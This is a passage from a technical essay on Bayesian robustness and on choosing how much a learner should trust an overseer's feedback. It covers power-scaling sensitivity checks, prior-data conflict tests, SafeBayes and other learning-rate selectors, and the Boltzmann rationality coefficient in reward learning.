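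If the analyst allows every possible prior, the posterior probability can usually be anything from 0 to 1, which is no help. A class of priors with one or two adjustable numbers is easy to handle but may leave out the kind of error that occurred. A common compromise is to restrict q, for instance to curves with a single peak.

The same 5% contamination gives the over-trusting learner a range of 99.2% to 99.8% for A, and the under-trusting learner a range of 4% to 14%. Both pass the check comfortably. Only the learner that uses the right accuracy gets a warning, because the check varies the prior but holds the likelihood fixed. *Likelihood distortion and Bayesian local robustness* (2024) observes that statisticians have paid much less attention to robustness to changes in the likelihood. Pericchi thought errors in the likelihood were typically more important than errors in the prior, though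 he left them to model selection and hypothesis tests.

Local methods measure how fast the answer changes as the prior begins to move. *Fast Measurements of Robustness to Changing Priors in Variational Bayes* (2016) takes the derivative of the posterior answer with respect to ε. For the calibrated learner, at ε = 0 and with all the contamination on A, each percentage point of contamination adds about 12 points to the probability of A. The derivative is quick to compute and doesn't require a search through a class of priors, but it is accurate only for small changes. At 5% contamination, it would predict a probability of 97%, but the true figure is 69%.

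### Power-scaling

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, turn the exponent into a local test. The analyst fits the model once, as usual, and gets a few thousand draws from the posterior. The method then raises the prior to a power α slightly above or below 1 while leaving the likelihood unchanged, and separately does the same to the likelihood with the prior unchanged.

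Neither change requires refitting the model. If the prior's density at a draw is p, the draw gets a weight of p^(α − 1), and the weighted draws approximate the new posterior. The same method works for the likelihood. A smoothing step stabilizes the largest weights and shows when the approximation has failed.

Next comes a measure of how far the posterior has moved, between 0 and 1, which compares the cumulative distributions before and after. Kallioinen and colleagues divide this distance by the change in log₂ α, to get a rate of movement per doubling of the power, and average the rates for a small increase and a small decrease. They treat a rate of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a normal posterior, this corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations per doubling. The analyst then reads the two rates together:

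| Sensitive to the prior's power? | Sensitive to the likelihood's power? | Usual diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The data dominate, as they should under a weak prior |
| Yes | Yes | Prior-data conflict: the prior favours hypotheses that make the data surprising |
| Yes | Little or none | The data are uninformative relative to the prior |

In the normal example with prior mean 0, doubling the prior's power lowers the posterior mean from 1.6 to 1.33, and doubling the likelihood's power raises it to 1.78. Near α = 1, the mean moves by about half a standard deviation per doubling, in opposite directions for the prior and the likelihood, which is the pattern seen when the two conflict.

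In one case study, Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body-fat percentage, which is awkward to measure directly, from thirteen easier measurements such as age, weight and the girth of various body parts. They gave every coefficient the same prior, a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates looked reasonable, but the coefficient for wrist girth had a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09, while no other coefficient's prior sensitivity was above 0.03. Wrist girth varies far less than abdomen girth (the variances were 0.83 and 102.65), so its coefficient has to be larger to have the same effect, and the common prior had been pulling it towards zero. After they rescaled the priors to suit each measurement, the wrist estimate went from −1.45 to −1.86 and its prior sensitivity fell to 0.00.

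In a second case study, the data were uninformative. Six measurements of each of 100 genuine and 100 counterfeit banknotes separate the two groups perfectly. All six coefficients were sensitive to the prior, but four had likelihood sensitivities below 0.05. When the separation is perfect, larger coefficients always fit a little better, so only the prior limits their size. The same happens when an overseer prefers A ten times out of ten. Under the Boltzmann model, no finite gap in reward fits best, so the learner's estimate of the gap depends heavily on its prior.

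The test can miss some kinds of sensitivity, since power-scaling makes a prior sharper or flatter but can't shift it towards higher or lower values. In a study of children's ear infections, the test flagged an unreasonable prior on one parameter but showed no sensitivity for several others, even though their estimates changed once Kallioinen and colleagues replaced that prior. To check larger changes, an analyst can vary the power over a wider range. *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025) proposes lowering the prior's power from 1 to 0, where only the data count, to see how strongly a trial's interim decision depends on the prior.

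### Which side is wrong

*Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) offers a more direct test. The prior and the likelihood together give the probability of each possible dataset before any data arrive. The test computes the probability of getting data at least as improbable as those observed. In one example, the prior for a success rate centres on 0.2 and has the weight of about 25 earlier trials. If nine of ten new trials succeed, the probability is 0.0001, compared with 0.74 if only one succeeds.

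In the normal example, the probability is 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for flagging a conflict, although power-scaling would already flag one. An exponent of 0.25 makes the four signals count as one and raises the probability to 0.16, so disagreement with the overseer is less surprising when the learner trusts it less.

Neither test shows whether the prior or the overseer is at fault. Kallioinen and colleagues had meant the prior in their body-fat study to be weak, so they had reason to suspect it when they found it was influencing one coefficient. They say that changing it might have been wrong if it had been based on real knowledge, and they advise against adjusting priors just to make the warnings stop. Evans and Moshonov tell the analyst to check the likelihood first and to look for a conflict with the prior only if the likelihood passes. The rest of their method assumes the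 likelihood is correct, which a learner unsure of its overseer can't do. An overseer who has misunderstood the question produces the same disagreement as a bad prior.

Penn's worked example is an invented cancer trial in which 18 of 40 patients respond to the drug. This result fits a prior pooled from two experts (with a probability of 0.50 on the same kind of test) but conflicts mildly with a sceptical prior centred on a 20% response rate. Penn also warns that his software's five measures of conflict all depend on the same distance between the prior and the data, so warnings from all five are no stronger evidence of conflict than a warning from one.

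Predicting held-out data can help in ordinary statistics. When Kallioinen and colleagues modelled crime rates in 47 US states, the prior that their test had flagged also predicted left-out states less well than an alternative. Held-out verdicts are weaker evidence because they come from the same overseer as the verdicts the learner trained on. If the overseer regularly prefers long answers, a learner that has picked up this preference will predict the held-out verdicts better.

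The learner still needs an estimate, and ordinary models give one between the prior and the data. In the example with nine successes in ten, the posterior mean is 0.4. The prior made a rate that high very unlikely, and a rate of 0.4 would produce nine or more successes in only about one in 600 sets of ten trials. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution*, object to compromises that contradict both sources. They review models that give one source a heavy-tailed distribution, which allows a greater chance that the source is far from the truth. As the disagreement grows, such a model partly or wholly rejects that source and keeps the other.

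The modeller decides in advance whether to give heavy tails to the learner's prior or to the overseer's signals. Gagnon (2021) studies the usual choice, a heavy-tailed prior, which would lead the learner to follow the overseer's signals when they conflict strongly with that prior. Heavy tails on the signals would make the learner fall back on its prior instead. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) notes that when the prior and the data conflict, even inferences designed to be robust become sensitive to the choice of prior.

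### Hypotheses with zero probability

A very small prior probability is a modest obstacle. If the learner gives A one chance in a million and knows that the overseer is 70% accurate, it favours A once A's lead reaches 17. At one chance in a billion, the lead must reach 25. If the prior is zero, no lead is enough, because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Raising the likelihood to a power above 1 doesn't change this. In the derivation by Bissiri and colleagues, the KL divergence is infinite for any belief that gives weight to a hypothesis the prior excludes, so no improvement in fit can offset it.

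Suppose that A is true but the learner is certain of B, and that 700 of the overseer's 1,000 verdicts favour A. Power-scaling does not reveal the conflict, because zero to any power is still zero and the posterior does not move. The test by Evans and Moshonov does detect it, because an overseer who is 70% accurate should have favoured A only about 300 times if B were true. However, a learner that can also revise its estimate of the overseer's accuracy will conclude that the overseer is right 30% of the time, and will treat each correct verdict as further evidence that the overseer is unreliable.

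Designers usually rule out a hypothesis by omitting it rather than by assigning it zero probability. For example, a robot's model of what people want may have no feature for what a person is correcting. Suppose an overseer marks answers down for length, but the learner's hypotheses concern only politeness and accuracy. If polite answers tend to be longer, the learner may conclude that the overseer dislikes politeness. More trust in the overseer makes the learner surer of this, but less trust doesn't fix the problem, because the prior it falls back on also leaves out length.

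A designer can guard against this by reserving some probability for "none of the above". Suppose the learner starts with 1% on the possibility that the listed hypotheses predict the verdicts no better than a coin toss, and 99% on B. The 1% rises to 12% after seven verdicts for A and three for B, and to 63% after fourteen and six. By then the learner has good reason to look for a hypothesis that isn't on its list, although further updating on the same list will not supply one.

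## Choosing the exponent from data

In the examples so far, the right exponent followed from the overseer's true accuracy, which is rarely known. Statisticians have proposed several ways to work out an exponent from the overseer's signals instead. The best known is SafeBayes, which Peter Grünwald introduced in 2012. He and Thijs van Ommen later tested it on a problem where ordinary Bayes goes badly wrong even though the data look harmless.

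### Points that look easy

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, asked a learner to predict a number y from a number x. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to normal noise around zero. On tails, they set both x and y to 0. The best prediction is therefore y = 0 everywhere. The learner's hypotheses were polynomials of degree up to 50, each with noise of the same unknown size at every x. They included the flat line y = 0, with substantial prior probability, so the model was wrong only about the noise.

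After 100 points, ordinary Bayes predicted a wiggly curve that was far from zero at most values of x. SafeBayes chose an exponent of about 0.4 and predicted well. Ordinary Bayes also did well when Grünwald and van Ommen removed the half of the data that lay exactly on the right answer and trained it only on the noisy points.

The points at (0,0) do harm because the model assumes equal noise everywhere. The flat line has only one noise level for both kinds of point, so its best-fitting variance is halfway between the two true ones, too large at x = 0 and too small elsewhere. A polynomial of high degree can bend towards the noisy points, which makes the noise look small. Normally this leads to poor predictions, because the curve misses new points by more than its noise estimate allows. Here, half of the new points land on (0,0), where the wiggly curves all pass close to zero, so their small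 noise estimate gives them an excellent score. Away from zero the curves differ from one another, so their average is more spread out there. The average of many bad curves can therefore imitate unequal noise, which no single curve in the model can do, and Bayes's rule favours the complicated polynomials as a result.

An overseer could produce similar data by scoring trivial answers perfectly and difficult ones erratically. A learner that assumes one noise level for all questions might then give the erratic scores too much weight.

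In their main experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen replaced the polynomials with fifty possible inputs, of which only four mattered. Ordinary Bayes had about three times the achievable squared error up to about the hundredth point, then recovered. With a hundred possible inputs, recovery took much longer. Changing the prior mostly didn't help, and standard methods for choosing between models, including cross-validation, also had severe problems. SafeBayes needed about twice as many points as when the model was correct, as one would expect when half of the points carry almost no information.

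Grünwald and van Ommen admit they chose the example "evilly" and that anyone who looked at the data would probably pick a better model. When they gave the easy points a little scatter, the problem persisted but was smaller. They don't know how often real data behave like this.

### The SafeBayes algorithm

SafeBayes treats the choice of exponent as a forecasting contest.

1. Write down a grid of exponents. The main experiments used 25 values from 1 down to 1/256, each about four fifths of the one before.
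2. For each exponent, go through the data in order. Before each new point, compute the tempered posterior from the points that came before it.
3. Score that posterior on the new point. Each hypothesis gets a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the point, and the score is the average of these losses over the posterior.
4. Add up the scores for each exponent and choose the exponent with the lowest total. If several tie, take the largest.

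The learner then computes its final posterior from all the data with the chosen exponent.

The third step contains the main idea. An ordinary Bayesian would first average the predictions of all the hypotheses and then compute the loss of that average. SafeBayes reverses the order:

ordinary Bayes: loss = −log(average of f(y | θ))

SafeBayes: loss = average of (−log f(y | θ))

Here θ is a hypothesis, f(y | θ) is the probability it gives to the new point, and both averages are over the tempered posterior. The SafeBayes loss is the learner's expected loss if it predicts with a single hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior.

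The difference shows up even with two hypotheses. Suppose that A and B are equally good and the overseer picks between them by tossing a coin, but the learner assumes that one of them is better and that the overseer is 80% accurate. If the learner considers "A is better" and "B is better" equally likely, its averaged prediction is that the next verdict will favour A with probability one half. This is correct, and its loss is log 2 = 0.69. But the first hypothesis gives a verdict for A a probability of 80% and the second gives it 20%, so the average of their losses is 0.92. The averaged prediction is better than that of either hypothesis, although the learner has learned nothing about which hypothesis to believe.

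### The mixability gap and hypercompression

The difference between the two losses, 0.22 in this example, is called the mixability gap. It is never negative, and it is zero when all the hypotheses that still have weight give the new point the same probability. A large gap therefore means that the posterior is still spread across hypotheses that make different predictions.

Checking the posterior only once can miss this. After 100 coin-toss verdicts, there is a 76% chance that the learner gives odds of at least 256 to 1 for one of the two equally good options, and the gap is then close to zero. But the tally returns to a tie about seven times on average in the first 100 verdicts, and each tie adds 0.22 to the cumulative gap. If the overseer really were 80% accurate, the tally would return to a tie less than once on average, however many verdicts arrived. Grünwald and van Ommen prove a more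 general version of this under simplified conditions, which their regression problem does not meet. A Bayesian who believes the model should expect the cumulative gap to grow very slowly, so a large cumulative gap is evidence that the model is wrong.

Grünwald and van Ommen use the term hypercompression for cases where the averaged prediction beats every hypothesis over a run of data. A better log score means that a code based on the predictions could store the data in fewer bits. If the model and prior were right, the chance that the averaged prediction would beat a hypothesis drawn from the prior by a total loss of K or more would be at most e^−K. In one run of the regression experiment, the margin reached about 30 after 90 points, which should happen less than once in ten trillion runs.

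SafeBayes removes the reward for hypercompression. On average, a hypothesis drawn from the posterior can't predict better than the best hypothesis in the model, so the SafeBayes loss is low only if most of the weight is on hypotheses that are good individually. For each exponent, the total loss splits into two parts:

SafeBayes loss = mixability gap + mix loss

where the mix loss is −(1/η) log(average of f(y | θ)^η), which is the ordinary Bayesian loss when η = 1. The mix loss falls as η rises, because the learner makes more use of the data. The gap tends to rise with η when the model is wrong in the harmful way. In the experiment with fifty inputs, it rose sharply at about η = 0.5, and on most runs the total was lowest near 0.4.

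This also explains why learning the exponent in the ordinary Bayesian way fails. Grünwald and van Ommen say their first instinct was to do this, by choosing the η whose averaged predictions had the lowest total loss. But hypercompression makes that total misleadingly low, and the method gave values close to 1. They also tried it in ridge regression, which uses a penalty to shrink all coefficients towards zero, with 1/η acting as the penalty. Choosing the penalty by ordinary Bayes gave the best results of all when the model was correct, but failed when half of the points were easy. Cross-validation also failed with the log score but worked with squared error.

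The theory covers fewer cases than the experiments. Grünwald's 2012 proof that SafeBayes finds the best hypothesis requires a limit on how much any two hypotheses can disagree about a data point, and it applies to the average of all the posteriors computed along the way, not the final one. In *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019), De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues extend the theory of suitable exponents to a family of models that includes logistic regression, the statistician's name for the Boltzmann model of comparisons. They show that with the right exponent, the posterior concentrates on the best approximation in the model even when the noise is badly misspecified, provided extreme values are rare enough.

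SafeBayes is not designed to get the odds right. In the ten-verdict example, the learner assumed an accuracy of 0.9 when the truth was 0.7, and it needed an exponent of 0.39 to get the odds right. But its SafeBayes loss, averaged over all the verdicts that such an overseer might give, is lowest at η = 1. "A is better" predicts the verdicts better than "B is better", so a larger exponent lowers the loss by moving weight to A faster, and the loss does not penalise excessive confidence in A.

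### Selectors that aim at the right uncertainty

Other methods choose the exponent to make the width of the posterior match the real uncertainty. Suppose an overseer scores answers, and the learner assumes the scores have a standard deviation of 1 around the true value when it is really 2. The learner's interval for the true value will be half as wide as it should be, and a nominal 95% interval will contain the true value only 67% of the time. An exponent of 1/4 corrects the width exactly, but it is difficult to find that exponent without knowing the real standard deviation.

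Wu and Martin (2020) tested SafeBayes against three such methods in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. Holmes and Walker's method calculates the information gain, or how far one observation would move the learner's beliefs, if the model were right. It then chooses the exponent that makes the real data move them equally far on average. In the example with the scores, this gives at best 1/2 rather than 1/4, and a value closer to 1 with a vague prior. At 1/2, the 95% interval contains the truth about 83% of the time.

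Lyddon, Holmes and Walker's method matches the posterior's spread to that of a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by randomly reweighting the data many times. With one unknown quantity, this gives the ratio D/V derived earlier, and so the same 1/4. Syring and Martin's method, generalised posterior calibration, tests coverage directly. It draws new datasets from the old one with replacement, computes a 95% region from each, and counts how many regions contain the original estimate. If too few do, it lowers the exponent and repeats the test.

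Wu and Martin ran all four on simulated data. In a linear regression with four coefficients, they made the size of the noise depend on one of the inputs but used a model with constant noise. In a second problem, they estimated a medical threshold, the smallest improvement in a measurement such as blood pressure at which patients tend to say a treatment worked. Their model was a logistic curve, but the true curve had a different shape. The table shows results for the most severe version of each problem, with 400 data points.

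| Method | What it aims at | Mean exponent, regression | Coverage of 95% regions, regression | Coverage of 95% intervals, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Prediction by single hypotheses | 0.78 | 84% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | Information gain | 0.89 | 81% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | Spread of a bootstrap | 1.25 | 69% | 24% |
| Syring and Martin | Coverage | 0.53 | 95% | 24% |

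In the regression, the method designed to achieve coverage did so. The bootstrap-matching method did worst. With only 100 data points, its average exponent was 2.45 and it covered the true value 38% of the time. All four methods had about the same squared error, so the exponent changed the posterior's width but hardly moved its centre. When the misspecification was mild, the methods performed similarly.

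No method worked for the threshold. Coverage was about 74% for all four methods with 100 points, and fell to between 23% and 29% with 400. The misspecified curve had centred the posterior in the wrong place, and the intervals shrank around that point as data were added. Wu and Martin fixed this by changing the loss to the number of patients each candidate threshold misclassified, which does not require assuming a curve. Coverage then rose to 96% with Syring and Martin's method, but only to 62% with SafeBayes, because it chose exponents close to 1.

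Newer proposals are faster or more conservative. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) gives a formula that agrees with the bootstrap-matching method when there is one unknown quantity. When there are several, one version of the formula never gives a larger exponent than that method, so its intervals are at least as wide in large samples. Onizuka also objects that Syring and Martin's exponent depends on the chosen coverage level, so computing both 90% and 95% intervals may produce two different posteriors.

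Syring and Martin's method is also slow. In simulations reported in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (Tanaka, 2026), it typically needed between 1,000 and 10,000 model fits, depending on the problem. Tanaka's method usually needs two. The first uses a trial exponent. The method uses this fit to estimate how much the posterior mean of one chosen quantity would shift if each data point counted slightly more. It then uses these shifts to estimate how much the mean would vary between samples. Finally, it multiplies the trial exponent by the ratio of the posterior variance to this sampling variance, and refits the model with the new exponent. Coverage was generally near 95%, though somewhat low in one kind of regression.

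Tanaka's method can also reweight whole groups of data points. In the example of the clerk who enters every verdict twice, the exponent stays at 1 if the method treats the records as independent. If it treats each pair as a unit, the estimated sampling variance doubles and the exponent correctly falls to one half. The same approach would work for verdicts from the same person, as long as the learner can group the verdicts by person and has data from enough people.

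### Predictive checks and held-out data

SafeBayes refits the model for every data point and every exponent, so 100 points and 25 exponents require 2,500 fits. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, needed a faster method for a model of how word meanings change over time, because a single fit can take hours. For each exponent, they simulated new datasets from the fitted model and compared how well the real and simulated data fitted. When a model follows the data too closely, the real data fit suspiciously well. As the exponent falls, the real data fit worse, until a statistical test rejects the model. Zafar and Nicholls chose the smallest exponent that the test did not reject at the 10% level. This choice improved predictions in every example they studied, but they note that it is easy to construct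 cases where the method fails.

*When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) shows that the check gives the same result for every exponent in a common case, linear regression with normal noise of a known size and a flat prior. Changing the exponent doesn't move the best-fitting line, so the real data fit equally well at every exponent. The fit of the simulated data doesn't change either, because the check compares each simulated dataset with the line that generated it. When the size of the noise is unknown and the prior is the standard uninformative one, the result depends on the exponent but not on the data. The method's choice is therefore fixed before any data arrive, usually at the smallest value on the grid. In Le's simulations, the resulting 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of new points and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from an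 exponent chosen on held-out data.

Held-out data also make a Bayesian treatment of the exponent η possible. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, split the data in two. The learner computes a tempered posterior from the first part for each exponent, then uses the second part as evidence about which exponent is best. The split avoids a problem with giving η a prior and estimating it from the same verdicts as everything else. Any probability below 1 is largest when raised to the power 0, so if the learner treated the tempered likelihood as the probability of the verdicts, the best fit would be η = 0, which ignores them. With the split, the learner gets a probability distribution over exponents, which includes the uncertainty about how much to trust the overseer.

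Lee and colleagues offer two versions. If the goal is prediction, the learner computes the probability of each held-out point separately and multiplies the results. If the goal is estimation, it computes the joint probability of all the held-out points, so a single setting of the model has to account for them all. With many held-out points, this second version favours the exponent whose posterior puts the most density on the setting that best fits the held-out data.

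McLatchie and colleagues found that predictions hardly depend on the exponent in large samples, which is a problem for the prediction version. They also found a different problem in small samples. In a simple example with few data points, cross-validation mostly chose an exponent of zero or infinity. Lee and colleagues reply that in their method the first part of the data stays the same size while the held-out part grows, so evidence about the exponent can accumulate. This helps most when the model has many unknowns relative to the data it trains on.

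### A bias that predicts well

All these methods use only the overseer's verdicts as evidence about the overseer. They can reveal that the verdicts are noisier than the learner assumed, or that they follow a pattern its model can't represent, but they can't reveal a bias that is the same in every verdict.

For instance, in the normal example used earlier, the learner's prior for how much better A is than B was centred on 0, and four signals averaging 2 gave an estimate of 1.6 at full trust. The learner chooses η from exponents up to 1, using the estimation version of the method by Lee and colleagues with a very large number of held-out signals from the same overseer.

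| Overseer | True difference | Average of held-out signals | Chosen exponent | Learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Noisier than the learner assumed | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 1.2 |
| Adds 2 points because A is longer | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The method works well for the second overseer. The first four signals were too high by chance and the held-out signals don't match them, so the method chooses a lower exponent, which brings the estimate closer to the truth. For the third overseer, the held-out signals include the same two extra points for length as the first four. The two sets match exactly, so the learner trusts the overseer fully. If the held-out signals had instead shown the true difference of 0, as an audit might, the method would have chosen an exponent of about 0.03 and given an estimate of 0.2.

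Any procedure that uses only the signals and the learner's model must return the same exponent for the first and third overseers, because they send the same signals. The bootstrap resamples those signals, so every resample has the same bias. Matching the posterior's variance to the sampling variance doesn't remove the bias either, because the sampling variance measures only how much the estimate would change with a new batch of signals from the same overseer, and the new batch would also be biased.

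Choosing exponents by how well they predict held-out verdicts can shift trust towards biased overseers. Suppose a learner gives each of three overseers a separate exponent, and two of them prefer longer answers while the third judges quality. If the held-out verdicts come equally from all three, most will favour length, so the learner will tend to predict them better by trusting the two biased overseers and discounting the one who is right.

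A bias that affects only some verdicts is easier to detect. If an overseer favours long answers only on medical questions, and the learner's model doesn't account for topic, the model will fit the verdicts poorly and a selector may lower the exponent. The lower exponent will also discount the overseer's sound verdicts on other topics.

Grünwald and van Ommen say their method suits problems where the hypothesis that best predicts the data is also the best one for the task. This holds for linear regression when the task is to keep squared error low, even if the noise is misspecified. In oversight, the data are verdicts and the task is to find good answers. If the overseer favours length, the hypothesis that best predicts the verdicts is that longer answers are better, and a learner that acts on it may choose worse answers as it becomes more confident. When the best predictor is not the best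 hypothesis for the task, Grünwald and van Ommen recommend a new model or a loss that fits the task, much as Wu and Martin did for the medical threshold. Wu and Martin could count misclassified patients because the data included each patient's own report. To count bad answers, a learner would need some answers whose quality it knew from a source other than the overseer.

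## The costs of overestimating and underestimating an overseer's reliability

A learner cannot fully determine an overseer's reliability from the overseer's signals, so it will often trust the overseer too much or too little. Researchers have compared these two mistakes most closely in reward learning, where a system infers what a person wants from the person's choices. This is called inverse reinforcement learning when the choices are actions, such as a driver's steering. Most such systems use the Boltzmann model, in which the assumed rationality coefficient β represents how much the system trusts the person.

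### β and the likelihood exponent

If a person picks option c, the Boltzmann model gives that choice the probability

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where the sum, called the normalising term, runs over every option the person could have picked. Taking the same formula with β = 1 and raising it to the power η gives

exp(η·r(c)) / (Σ exp(r(c′)))^η

The numerators match when β equals η, but β acts inside the normalising sum and the exponent acts outside it. The two are interchangeable if every hypothesis has the same normalising term, as with "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1", but otherwise they can favour different answers. Suppose seven of ten verdicts favour A, and the learner is comparing the hypotheses that A is better by 1 and that A is better by 3. At β = 1, it favours the smaller gap by 29 to 1. An exponent of a quarter reduces this to 2.3 to 1, and no positive exponent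 can reverse it. Lowering β to a quarter does reverse it, to 1.5 to 1 for the larger gap, because a person that noisy is more likely to pick A seven times if A is much better.

### Three propositions

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, uses three propositions to explain why overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

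The first proposition fails once the normalising term is included, because its proof compares only the numerators. According to the proposition, if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood answer whatever β the learner assumes, so underestimating a faultless person would not harm the best guess. But if A is truly better by 0.5 and the person picks A, a learner with β = 1 gives that choice a probability of 0.62 under the true reward and 0.88 under a reward that puts A ahead by 2. For a choice between two options, the true reward still makes a faultless choice more probable, at any positive β, than any reward that ranks the options the other way round.

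The second proposition is that the learner grows more confident as its assumed β rises. At β = 0, every choice is equally probable under every reward, so the learner keeps its prior. As β grows without limit, the learner rules out every reward under which the person's choice was not the best available. The argument covers these two extremes and assumes a uniform prior. If the prior conflicts with the overseer's signal, confidence can fall before it rises. In the ten-verdict example with prior odds of 10 to 1 for B, a learner that assumes an accuracy of 0.64 ends at even odds, so it is less confident than a learner that ignored the verdicts.

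If the person picks an option that is worse than the best one by d, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β·d). A single mistake therefore lowers the true reward's likelihood exponentially in the assumed β. When d = 1, the upper limit is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 10.

Whether a wrong estimate of the person's reliability, β, misleads the learner depends on how well rival rewards explain the same choices. Suppose a person answers ten questions. Under the true reward, nine answers are right by 0.3 each and the tenth is wrong by 3, a mistake that a person with β = 1 would make about 5% of the time. Under a rival reward, the nine answers are each wrong by 0.3 and the tenth question is a tie. A learner that assumes the correct β of 1 favours the true reward by 1.4 to 1, and one that assumes 0.3 favours it by 1.3 to 1. A learner that assumes β = 5 favours the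 rival by 2.2 to 1, and one that assumes β = 10 favours it by 10 to 1, because at these values the one large mistake is stronger evidence against the true reward than the nine slightly better answers are for it.

### Simulated people and seven real ones

Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles. A reward function gives each of four colours a value, and the learner has to work out the values from demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, or emergency stops, where a person watches the robot's planned route and chooses when to halt it. One learner always assumed β = 1. Another was first calibrated. The simulated person gave it five pieces of feedback on each of four reward functions it already knew, and it used the β that best fitted that feedback. A third was told the true β. Each learner then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward function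 and acted on its average estimate.

Calibration estimated β to within about 0.05 on average, and the calibrated learner did about as well as the one given the true β. The learner with β = 1 had much higher regret when the person was noisier than β = 1 implies. When the person was more reliable than that, its estimates of the colour values were further off than the other learners', but its regret was about the same. Ghosal and colleagues say the regret was similar because quite different reward values can lead to the same route.

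They then simulated people whose errors were systematic. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards, people with an extremal bias attended mainly to the most intense moments, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Calibrating β lowered regret for demonstrations from the first two groups. With myopia and the extremal bias combined, regret was 0.37 for the learner that assumed β = 1, 0.11 for the calibrated learner, and 0.05 for a learner with an exact model of both biases, on a scale where 1 is as bad as acting at random. Calibration did not help with optimists. Even where it helped, regret often stayed well above that of a learner with an exact model. The Boltzmann model fitted severely myopic people well, but so many rewards explained their behaviour equally well that the learner could not identify the right one.

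The study with real people had seven participants, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the demonstrations hard: participants steered with arrow keys at six steps a second, and the agent kept sliding if they did nothing. For comparisons, they had unlimited time and a count of the steps each route spent on each colour. When the learner used demonstrations, β values fitted on the other four reward functions gave better results than assuming β = 1 (p = 0.02). The difference was not significant for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001).

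The participants could see the reward function on the screen, so the learner knew what they were aiming at. This is rarely possible outside the laboratory. When no accurate estimate of β is available, Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the side of underestimating it.

### When the learner chooses its questions

That advice is based on learners that took whatever feedback they were given. A learner that chooses its questions also uses β to predict how much each question will teach it. Suppose it wants to know whether A is better than B by 1 or worse by 1, and considers both equally likely. A person with β = 10 would almost never get this wrong, so one comparison gives nearly one bit of information. A learner that assumes β = 1 for this person expects only 0.16 bits from the comparison and may well ask a different question.

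In one experiment, Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons, and a learner that assumed 1 for all three. They corrected β separately for choosing questions and for interpreting the answers. Correcting it for choosing questions made a large difference. They attributed this to the learner underrating comparisons, but the same learner also overrated demonstrations tenfold, so the experiment doesn't isolate that error. In another simulation, the learner assumed 10 for everything, while the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. There, the β used for interpreting answers mattered more than the β used for choosing questions. The learner still mostly chose demonstrations, which were the most reliable feedback, but it gave them far too much weight.

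A learner that underestimates a person's reliability equally across all kinds of feedback can still ask for the wrong kind. Ghosal and colleagues found that a learner gains more information from comparisons than from demonstrations when the person is unreliable at both, and that the reverse is true when the person is reliable at both. A demonstrator can choose any possible route, but many routes reveal little about the reward, and an erratic demonstrator will often choose one of those. A comparison can limit the person to two informative options. So a learner that mistakes a reliable person for an unreliable one will ask for comparisons when it would have learned more from demonstrations.

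### A wrong β with plenty of data

The harm from a wrong β can shrink or disappear as data accumulate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that an error of any size in the Boltzmann model's β does not stop a learner with unlimited data from ranking all policies (rules for choosing actions) in the right order. For example, a learner that assumes half the true β infers rewards twice their true size, but doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged.

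By this standard, the Boltzmann model is not robust to any other error. It is robust to many more if the learner only has to identify the best policies. In that case, the person only needs to have some chance of taking every action and to take the best ones most often. A model that assumes a faultless person is not robust to any misspecification, even by this weaker standard. Assuming that someone never errs is therefore a different kind of mistake from assuming too large a finite β.

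The experiments by Ghosal and colleagues used little data and restricted the candidate rewards to vectors of length 1. Under that restriction, a learner can't shrink the reward to account for a noisy person. It has to explain the noise with a reward that makes the person's options about equally good, and that reward may be wrong.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, varied the amount of data. They simulated demonstrators at four levels of β, from random to optimal, and trained learners on each demonstrator, assuming each of the four values in turn, over 30 runs. They compared the probability the learner gave to the best action with the probability the demonstrator gave it. When data were scarce, the learner did best if it deliberately underestimated the demonstrator's reliability. With more demonstrations, up to fifteen, the assumed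 β explained more of the differences in performance. Overall, slight underestimation still looked safer than overestimation. These demonstrators followed the Boltzmann model exactly, so the test doesn't cover biased ones. Griffith and colleagues had given the opposite advice, but their learner received plentiful feedback.

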